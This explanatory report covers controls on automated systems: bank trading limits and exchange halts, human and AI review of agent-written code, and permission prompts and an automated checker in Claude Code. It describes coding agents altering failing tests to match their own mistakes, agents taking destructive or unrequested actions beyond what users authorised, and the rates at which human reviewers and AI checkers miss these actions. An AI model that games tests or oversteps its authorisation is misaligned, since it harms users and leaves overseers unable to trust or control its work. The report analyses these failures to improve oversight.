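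The staff responsible for noticing the order missed it. The team that normally watched such trades had planned leave and handed over to another desk at 8:48. Eight minutes later, that desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders within about six seconds and did not act on them. As share prices fell, its staff phoned colleagues and searched the news for a cause, but did not at first suspect their own bank. A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the order had been cancelled, and followed up four hours later when it got no reply.

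At 9:07 the trader saw a large and growing short position on a risk screen. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order and succeeded at 9:10:30. The sales had lasted just under 14 minutes and cost Citigroup $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% in the first five minutes.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the bank did not extend it to London until eleven days after the incident. A $4 billion limit catches only very large errors, since it is 69 times what the trader meant to sell. Citigroup also cut the limit on each stock within a basket from $2 billion to $250 million.

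Another control suspended trading in a stock once the price had moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Staff had weakened it by raising the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the threshold for the next two years. The control suspended only eight orders during the error. Citigroup returned the threshold to 5% that same week.

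These controls apply whether a fixed program or an AI model decides what to trade. The FCA, following EU law, counts trading as algorithmic when a computer sets details such as an order's timing, price or quantity with little or no human involvement. An AI agent that picks its own trades fits that description. A cap on order value works equally well on such an agent because it doesn't depend on why the agent placed the order. The duty to test is harder to meet. The EU regulation requires testing methods that ensure an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", but a language model can react to a small change in its input in ways that no test covered.

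### How an exchange pauses trading

Brokers' limits protect the market only if every broker sets them well. Exchanges therefore have their own mechanisms for stopping trading, which respond to prices regardless of who is trading. One operated during the *flash crash* of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes.

Much of the selling took place in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Between 2:30 and 3:00 that afternoon, E-mini trading volume was ten times its average and the number of waiting buy orders fell sharply, according to *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee* from FIA, a futures industry association. At 2:45, CME, the exchange that lists the contract, paused trading in it for five seconds.

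CME designed this pause to interrupt a chain reaction of *stop-loss orders*, instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. Suppose the contract trades at 1,100 and many investors have left orders to sell at 1,095, 1,090 and so on down. The pause then works as follows:

1. A large sale pushes the price down to 1,095 and triggers the first group of stop-loss orders.
2. The exchange's computer calculates how far these sales would push the price, including any further stop-loss orders they would trigger.
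3. If the price would fall beyond a permitted range, the computer stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still place, change and cancel orders.
4. Buyers who think the price is too low have time to place orders.
5. Trading resumes at a price that balances the waiting orders.

Five seconds is too short for a person to work out why the market is falling, but long enough for trading programs, and people who already know what price they would pay, to respond. After the five-second pause on May 6, the gap between the best buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, though far fewer orders were waiting than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an advisory committee regulators set up after the crash thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news. We can't tell from a single episode how far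 prices would have fallen without the pause.

In June 2010 the SEC introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. If a share's price moved more than 10% from its highest or lowest level of the previous five minutes, all US exchanges stopped trading it for five minutes. From April 2013 *price bands* gradually replaced this rule. In the basic version, the band extends 5% above and below the average price of the last five minutes. For a share that has averaged $20, exchanges will not carry out trades below $19 or above $21. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Because the band moves with the average, the price can change a great deal in an hour but not in a few seconds.

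The first version of the trading pause was in force when Knight's router failed, but the router still ran for 45 minutes. Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%. However, a price can move 10% over 45 minutes without moving that far in any five-minute period, and pausing one stock would not have stopped the router from trading the other 153. A limit inside the firm is better suited to this kind of fault because it stops the bad orders at their source and lets everyone else keep trading.

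A third kind of halt covers the whole market. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day in shares and in index futures, as CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. CME's futures also pause when prices move too far too fast in either direction. The brokerage Interactive Brokers records several such pauses on April 9, 2025, after the announcement of a tariff pause.

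### Whether halts calm a market

Supporters of trading halts argue that they give people time to absorb news, find money to cover losses and return with orders. The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1989 that a halt only postpones price swings. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam used a 1994 model to show how the prospect of a halt could make a fall worse. If a market has dropped 6% and trading will stop for the day if the fall reaches 7%, an investor who planned to sell tomorrow may sell now to avoid being locked in overnight. If enough investors do this, their sales push the fall to 7%. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

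The effect of a trading pause is hard to measure because pauses occur only when prices are already moving violently. To address this, Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, examined 1,513 pauses in individual Nasdaq stocks between June 2010 and June 2014. They compared these with similar price swings in the same stocks before the pause rule existed, when no trader could have expected a pause.

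Their results support both sides. Pauses tended to break runs of rising or falling prices. Traders willing to buy in a fall, or sell in a rise, became more active even before the pause began, apparently because they felt protected from extreme losses. Their orders during a pause were also a useful guide to where the price would settle. But the rule made prices more volatile before a pause and for up to thirty minutes afterward. It also widened the gap between buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive.

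Most of the adjustment happened soon after a pause began. Hautsch and Horvath conclude that having a pause at all matters more than how long it lasts, which fits the apparent success of CME's five-second pause.

Evidence on market-wide halts is less favourable. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market with and without such a halt. In the model, volatility rises sharply as prices approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely, and they report that market data support this prediction. In an MIT Sloan article about the research, Chen questions whether it was necessary to pause the market so often during a fundamental shock.

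The clearest failure of a market-wide circuit breaker was in China, which in January 2016 introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on January 4 and January 7, and regulators then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price changes and contributed to volatility. China's thresholds were unusually close together and small investors dominate its trading, so the episode is weak evidence against the American rule, whose thresholds are much further apart.

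Other studies examine limits on how far a single share's price can move in a day. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that, on one measure, the pull of a share's upper limit on its price grew sixfold when the market index came within 3% of triggering a market-wide halt, though this finding is based on a small group of shares. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that earlier findings on whether such limits work are contradictory.

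Some of the disagreement may come from mixing up different kinds of price movement. The economist Lawrence Harris argued in 1998 that a halt can help when uninformed trading has pushed prices out of line, but gets in the way when prices are responding to real news. A broken router like Knight's causes the first kind of movement, while a change in tariffs causes the second. An exchange's computer can't distinguish the two because it receives only orders and prices. That is a reason to keep automatic pauses short and to rely on each firm's own limits for faults like Knight's.

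## Code review when AI agents write the code

A broker can cap what its software buys because every order has a price and a quantity. Software teams have no comparable number for the damage a change to a program could do, so they ask people to judge the risk. In *code review*, a developer proposes a change, and a colleague reads it, comments on it and eventually approves it. The team then *merges* the change, adding it to the shared code used to build the product.

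Code review descends from the formal inspections that Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, described in 1976. Several people studied the same code, then met with a moderator to look for errors together. Groups that read faster caught fewer errors, so the method came with recommended reading speeds. Meetings were expensive, and many teams later switched to having one or two colleagues read the changed lines on their own. In 2006 SmartBear, a company that sells review software, published a study of such reviews at Cisco. Reviewers reported fewer faults per line when a change was large or when they read it quickly, and SmartBear advised them to read no more than a few hundred lines at a sitting. The study counted only the faults that reviewers reported, so a large, simple change that contained few faults could look badly reviewed.

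Reviewers used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior engineer could write it, as Osmani (2026) notes in *Agentic Code Review*. Agents now write code faster than anyone can read it.

### What two vendors measured

The largest sets of figures come from two companies that sell tools for managing software teams. Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters in which developers used AI tools least with the two in which they used them most. The median time a change spent in review rose by 441.5%. Merges that neither a person nor an AI had reviewed rose by 31.3%. Incidents (failures in the live product) per merged change rose by 242.7%.

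These results are correlations. AI use grew over the two years, but other changes at those companies, such as layoffs or a new product, may also have affected the results. Faros published only statistically significant results, which favours large effects. It also gives no starting level for unreviewed merges, so a rise of 31.3% could mean from 3% of changes to 4%, or from 30% to 39%.

The incident figures are hard to reconcile. Faros reports that monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged changes per developer by 16.2%. In a group of constant size, incidents per change would then rise by about 36%, not the reported 243%. The gap could arise if the figures came from different companies, or if a few teams that started with hardly any incidents had enormous percentage increases. The bug figures agree better, at 54% more per developer and 28.7% more per change. Quality probably fell, but the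 reported tripling of incidents per change is doubtful.

Agents opened fewer than 1% of the changes in the Faros data on their own initiative, so the figures mostly describe developers who used AI tools and submitted the result themselves. LinearB's *Software Engineering Benchmarks Report ‘26* (2026) covers 8.1 million changes and separates the two groups. A quarter of the changes in each row exceeded the value shown:

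| Author of the change | Lines changed | Wait for a reviewer | Time in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 157 | 3.4 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Person with AI | 408 | 8.3 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Agent | 293 | 17.6 hours | 6.4 hours |

Changes that people wrote with AI were 2.6 times as large as those they wrote without it, but got through review in about three-quarters of the time. LinearB suspects that reviewers scan the AI-assisted changes for obvious problems. Time in review includes breaks, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading, but careful reviewers would be expected to take longer on much larger changes.

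Teams merged 32.7% of agents' changes within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of people's changes. LinearB thinks many of the agents' changes were abandoned because no person was pushing to get them merged, and because companies give agents low-priority work. Reviewers might also have been rightly rejecting bad code. LinearB warns that correlation is not causation. Its month-by-month comparison of agents ends in September 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

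Either the agent or the reviewer may abandon a code review before the change is merged. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort*, a January 2026 study described by Osmani, examined 33,707 changes written by agents. Teams merged about 28% of them almost instantly, but agents tended to abandon a change once a reviewer gave subjective feedback. Osmani also cites a paper which found that reviewers had abandoned 38% of the agent changes that went unmerged.

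Reviewers also have more to work out when an agent writes the code. A colleague can explain the reasoning behind a change, but an agent's reasoning is usually not kept once the code is finished. *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, a study of developers' online posts that Osmani quotes, includes a reviewer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Osmani wants agents to attach a record of what they were trying to do and which options they ruled out. This would save reviewers time if the record were accurate, but they would have to check that too.

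Studies disagree about whether strong engineering practices protect a team. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, concluded from surveys in 2025 that they do. Faros found that teams with such practices suffered as much as the rest, and argues that surveys capture how productive developers feel. Developers can misjudge their own productivity. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a study in which experienced developers thought AI had sped them up when it had made them 19% slower. But the Faros data have the weaknesses described above, so the question is still open.

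### Confident reviewers who miss the fault

Even when someone reviews an agent's code, the review can fail. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short programming tasks. In every task, a coding agent wrote one function and the participant decided when it was good enough to hand over. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a *silent defect*, a fault that the supplied automatic checks did not detect, and in the other two it visibly failed the checks. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

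Participants failed to fix the silent defect in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than trust the checks, such as running the code on an example or questioning the agent. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it at once, because the balance should be zero. In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, like rerunning the supplied example. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they looked at the evidence and didn't realise what it meant.

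The overall miss rate of 61% depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. The tasks were short and nothing real was at stake. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did. Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the defect, although they presumably spent some of that time fixing it.

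Code review may not get easier as agents improve. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers call this result suggestive because the second group contained only six people. But it resembles the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described, in which a more reliable agent produces fewer failures to keep the reviewer alert.

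Feedback may help people fix more defects. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though some of this may be due to practice. Their confidence hardly changed, so a manager would learn little by asking reviewers how sure they are. Asking how thoroughly they checked is slightly more useful, since people who caught one defect and missed the other tended to rate their checking as more thorough for the one they caught.

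### Review inside AI companies

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that counting lines overstates the productivity gain, but a reviewer still has to read the lines. Anthropic calls human review "a new bottleneck". An engineer who used to spend four hours a week reviewing colleagues' changes would need 32 hours to read eight times as much at the same pace.

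At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before anyone can merge them. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. The checks in place at the time had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is an improvement. But the test can't show how many bugs people catch that the reviewer would miss, because bugs that people caught never caused incidents. Anthropic also doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised in the test.

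A higher volume of code can also outweigh the gain. Suppose each line is as likely as before to contain such a bug. If a third fewer bugs get through per line but engineers merge eight times as many lines, more than five times as many bugs reach users. Whether Claude's code is as good as people's is a matter of opinion at Anthropic, where many of the staff think it was worse in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

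Osmani also cites Anthropic's figure that its review tool raised the share of changes receiving a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Before the tool, about five in six changes got no more than a glance and an approval. Because AI review often replaced these cursory approvals, comparing it with careful human reading is a little unfair.

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by…* reports Google's statement that AI generates three-quarters of its new code and human developers then review it. The share was 25% in October 2024. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. Neither figure measures how closely anyone read the code, since a developer can steer an agent through a task and see that the program runs without opening the file.

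### Stand-ups, questions and divided attention

Developers also learn of each other's mistakes in conversation. At a daily stand-up meeting, team members briefly describe what they have done and what is holding them up, and a listener may notice that two people are about to break each other's work. This depends on speakers understanding the work they describe, which is less likely when agents did it.

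The Faros data contain an indirect sign that stand-ups are not working well. As AI use rose, developers dealt with 67.4% more changes a day, and the number of tasks marked as in progress but inactive for a week rose by 26%. A team that meets every working day would hold about five stand-ups in that time. Stalled work should be the easiest problem to catch in a meeting, because nobody has to read code to notice it. The figures have the same weaknesses as the rest of the Faros comparison, and some of the stalled tasks may be experiments that no one minds leaving unfinished.

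Questions to colleagues are an even less formal check. When a junior developer asks a senior one how to do something, the senior developer learns of the plan and can object before any code is written. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their work with Claude and interviewed 53 of them. Employees had begun taking questions to Claude first that they used to take to colleagues, and one senior employee said that junior people came with questions less often. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior, and it took experience to see the danger. If a junior employee asks only Claude, nobody with that experience hears the plan. Some staff also worried that they were losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. The survey dates from August 2025, when the models needed more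 help than they do now, so the shift has probably gone further.

The number of agents one person can follow depends on how long each agent works alone and how much attention it then needs. Suppose an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention. One person can keep five agents busy, attending to one while the other four work. If agents improve and can work alone for 40 minutes, the same person can run nine, but only if each still needs just five minutes of attention. If the person checks everything an agent has done, an agent that works twice as long produces about twice as much to check, and the limit stays at about five.

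In practice, most people run only one or two agents at once. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analysed 30 days of records from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At their busiest, 84% of users had one or two sessions going, and only 4.7% had four or more. Even the heavier users spent over 80% of their active time with a single agent running. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, suspects that attention is the limit. Preference may also play a part. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers enjoyed working with agents but wanted to stay in charge.

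The users with four or more sessions also committed more code per hour. They may already have been more motivated or more skilled, and a count of commits doesn't show whether they noticed their agents' mistakes. The records also leave out any helper agents that a session starts, so a developer with one window open may be responsible for a dozen agents.

### Smaller changes, independent tests and risk tiers

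The easiest way to help reviewers keep up is to make each change smaller. The average change in the Faros data grew by 51.3%, and Faros recommends limiting the size of changes that coding agents make. A reviewer can hold a 150-line change in mind and is more likely to spot a faulty condition in it. But splitting 3,000 lines into twenty changes doesn't reduce the total amount of code to read. It can also hide faults in how the changes fit together, such as when one change removes a safety check because another was supposed to add it elsewhere.

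Tests can replace some of the human reading of code if they are written independently of the agent that wrote it. An agent that misunderstands refunds and writes code that ignores them will also write tests that this code passes. Osmani advises reviewers to read changes to the tests more carefully than changes to the code, because an agent may alter a failing test to match its own mistake. It is safer for a person, or a separate agent that has not seen the code, to write the tests from the requirements before the work begins. These tests catch violations of the requirements, including those introduced by later changes. They miss anything that nobody thought to require, and Romanchuk and Bondar argue that passing tests may discourage people from looking further.

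A study of agents doing other kinds of work supports fixing the requirements early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering research questions. The error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against it appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues think that controls such as fixing the task terms at the start and having independent judges read the unused evidence would have addressed most of the errors. They used an AI model to annotate the runs and did not test the controls.

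Teams can also review riskier changes more thoroughly. Osmani would give a change to a settings file an automatic check and a quick look. A change to payment code would get two different AI reviewers, a security check and review by a person who owns that system. Faros wants people to review security and customer-facing services and would let AI review the rest, as long as nothing merges without review. This fits what developers say they want. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a system for adjusting how much freedom a coding agent has, surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred to check in at milestones, and two preferred to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up.

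The weakness of tiered review is the sorting, because a reviewer who ranked changes by size or file type might have put Knight Capital's reused flag in the lowest tier. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort* describes a filter that uses such signals. Osmani reports that it works well, but it predicts which changes will take up a reviewer's time, not which ones are dangerous. A team should rank changes by what they could break, and read a random sample of the lowest tier to find dangerous changes that the ranking missed.

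### AI reviewers

AI reviewers don't tire, and they took part in reviewing a quarter of the changes in the Faros data. They are good at finding faults that are visible in the code itself, such as an unhandled error or a security hole. According to Osmani, Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of its review tool's findings as wrong. Independent tools vary more. In one benchmark he cites, Greptile caught 82% of bugs and its rival CodeRabbit caught 44%, but Greptile raised more false alarms.

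AI reviewers are less good at noticing that a requirement is missing or that a feature shouldn't be built at all. A reviewer may also share the mistakes of a coding agent built on the same model, so Osmani recommends using two tools that work differently. His evidence is an engineer's trial in which four AI reviewers flagged 617 places in the code across 146 real changes. For 93.4% of those places, only one of the four reviewers flagged the code.

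There is a less comforting way to read that result. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for faults:

estimated total = found by first reviewer × found by second reviewer / found by both

If two reviewers each find 20 faults and only two are the same, the estimated total is 200, of which they have found 38. The method assumes that the reviewers search independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. Tools that specialise in different kinds of fault overlap less, which makes the estimate too high, and some of the 617 places may have been false alarms. Very little overlap between reviewers still suggests that a third would find many more faults.

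### Gradual release and merging unread

Some faults appear only when real people use the software. In a *gradual release*, a team gives the new version to a small share of users first. Monitoring software compares the new version's error rate with the old version's, then automatically either extends the release to more users or restores the old version (a *rollback*).

Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a second and normally fails on 0.1% of them. A new version that fails on 1% is released to one user in a hundred, so it receives ten requests a second. In ten minutes it handles 6,000 requests and fails on about 60, compared with six for the old version. A monitor that raises an alarm above Shewhart's three-sigma limit, about 13 failures here, would almost certainly detect the fault. A full release would have caused about 6,000 failures in the same time. Smaller faults take much longer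 to detect. If the failure rate rises only to 0.12%, the monitor needs about 225,000 requests, or more than six hours, for an even chance of detecting the change.

A monitor that counts errors misses any fault that doesn't produce one. The code that ignored refunds would run without errors and charge people the wrong amount. A rollback restores the program, but not the data it has already damaged or the emails it has sent, and at Knight, undoing the latest change made things worse. Gradual release works best with one change at a time, because the team then knows which change caused a problem. Only a tenth of the Faros data records releases. In that tenth, teams released about 11% less often as AI use rose, while Faros developers in general merged more. If the teams releasing less often were also merging more, each of their releases now contains more changes.

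The last option is to merge without any human review. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who works alone and ships about 40 changes a day, or one every 12 minutes of an eight-hour day. Chen runs 20 to 30 agents at once and has largely stopped reading their code. He writes detailed plans before they start, which lets him catch bad ideas before any code exists, and he steps in when an agent gets stuck. He relies on an automatic gate, which checks the code before it merges, to catch mistakes in carrying out the plan.

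Osmani thinks this is reasonable for one person with no team and no ten-year-old system to maintain, but dangerous for a company with many users. Chen chose to stop reviewing and built something to replace it, whereas Osmani suspects that the teams in the Faros data merged more code unread because their reviewers couldn't keep up.

A team that stops reading code changes also loses its understanding of how the system fits together, which tests and AI reviewers don't supply. People used to learn this by reading one another's changes, and they drew on it when the system broke. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of the 21 developers feared losing their understanding of their own code, almost as many as the 13 who feared subtle bugs that pass review. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason, "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

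## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

A code reviewer sees the code an agent wrote but not the commands it ran while writing it. The agent may have run hundreds, and a command can delete a database or send out a password without leaving any trace in the code. Coding agents therefore also let users approve actions before they happen. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (text instructions to the computer's operating system). A prompt shows the proposed action, and the user can allow it, refuse it or, often, tell Claude Code not to ask again about similar actions. In plan mode, the agent reads the files and writes a plan, and normally can't edit anything until the user approves the plan.

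A prompt helps only if the user can tell what the command will do. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Uninformative prompts contributed to the damage in 31 of them, and automatic approval contributed in 80. Some users had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

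### What users do with the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of whole plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks many users approve single prompts by reflex. That is probably right, but the percentages don't prove it. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so someone who read each one carefully would also approve nearly all of them. People may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach.

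People have understandable reasons to stop reading permission prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, a user has to read for almost three hours, on average, to find one dangerous command. Someone who approves everything unread would still be right 999 times in a thousand. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that checking defeats the point of a fast agent because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the same paper's survey of 107 practitioners, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher, since people may not notice or admit it.

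Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could be chance. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This link remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who read line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were more careful with some risky actions, such as destructive commands.

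Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python command, which practically allows everything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue by silently widening what the agent may do.

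Experienced users let coding agents act without step-by-step approval more often, but they also interrupt them more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in over 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

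That may be true, but most interruptions were probably not about safety. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more guidance. Watching also does little to stop a single destructive command, which can finish before the user has read it.

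### A dangerous command in every session

To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to *auto mode*, a Claude Code setting in which an automated checker makes these decisions.

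The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the checker blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked six that the checker had allowed. The rest of the table follows from these numbers:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
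| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both a tester and the checker to approve each command before it ran would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the checker alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the checker missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes were independent of the checker's, so the commands that got past the checker were also harder for people to spot.

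Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous command. If the timing was not random, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Fatigue within the session explains little of the overall result. If all the testers had done as well as those early in a session, they would have blocked about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, which accounts for only 36 of the 910 they approved. Most testers approved the dangerous command even when they were fresh. They may have been used to approving prompts in their ordinary work, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

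The study has other limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in showing that the agent can run safely without interruptions. An engineer connected to a live customer database has more to lose than a paid tester and might read the prompts more carefully. The commands were plainly dangerous, so the checker's 89% may not hold for commands that are harmful only in a particular context.

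People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. They had a far easier job than Anthropic's testers, because each prompt described the action in plain language, there were only 18 prompts, and more than a third were worth refusing.

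A second group in Yan's experiment reviewed only the ten actions that an AI checker had escalated, which included all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9% of these, so cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not make people stricter. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan calls all seven actions overreach, but some are a matter of taste. For example, 30 of 34 people in the first group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight.

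### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, looking at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. All came from users who had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. An AI model scored how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual sessions also had a higher rate of unrequested harm at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

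These percentages can't show which mode is safer, because they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system also flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which did serious harm. If the system flagged all the harmful sessions, for a total of 1,000 flagged in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged or how many there were in all. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because mistakes on their systems would do more damage.

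### How the automated checker works

Auto mode is now the starting mode for most Claude Code sessions. When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. It applies fixed rules. If the user has written a rule that allows or forbids a command, the rule usually settles the matter. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any program, because they would bypass the checker.
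2. It lets through most actions that only read files, and most edits inside the project folder. The user can review these edits later.
3. It sends almost everything else to a second AI model, the checker. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't argue its case, and an attacker can't address the checker through a web page.
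4. If the checker blocks the action, the agent receives a reason. It then usually looks for a safer route or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

When a coding agent runs unattended, there may be nobody to approve an action at the last step. The agent then skips the blocked action and keeps working.

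*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the checker's two stages. A quick first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the action before deciding whether to block it. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, adding the second stage raised the share of actions wrongly allowed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for both stages together could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

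Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% would produce about 58 blocks an hour in the fleet of twenty agents introduced earlier, the workload at which a lone reviewer needed 25 minutes per case. Auto mode keeps most of these false alarms away from people by sending each block back to the agent first.

### Limits that the user never stated

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

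In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report an independent test that found the same weakness in three products. They gave the agents tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs, and many of the requests left out a limit. One asked the agent to remove old experiment files without saying that it could delete only the user's own. The agents sometimes proposed actions beyond the intended limits, and the products' permission checkers approved most of them: 13 of 24 in Claude Code (54%), 28 of 35 in Alibaba's Qwen Code (80%) and 78 of 84 in OpenAI's Codex (93%).

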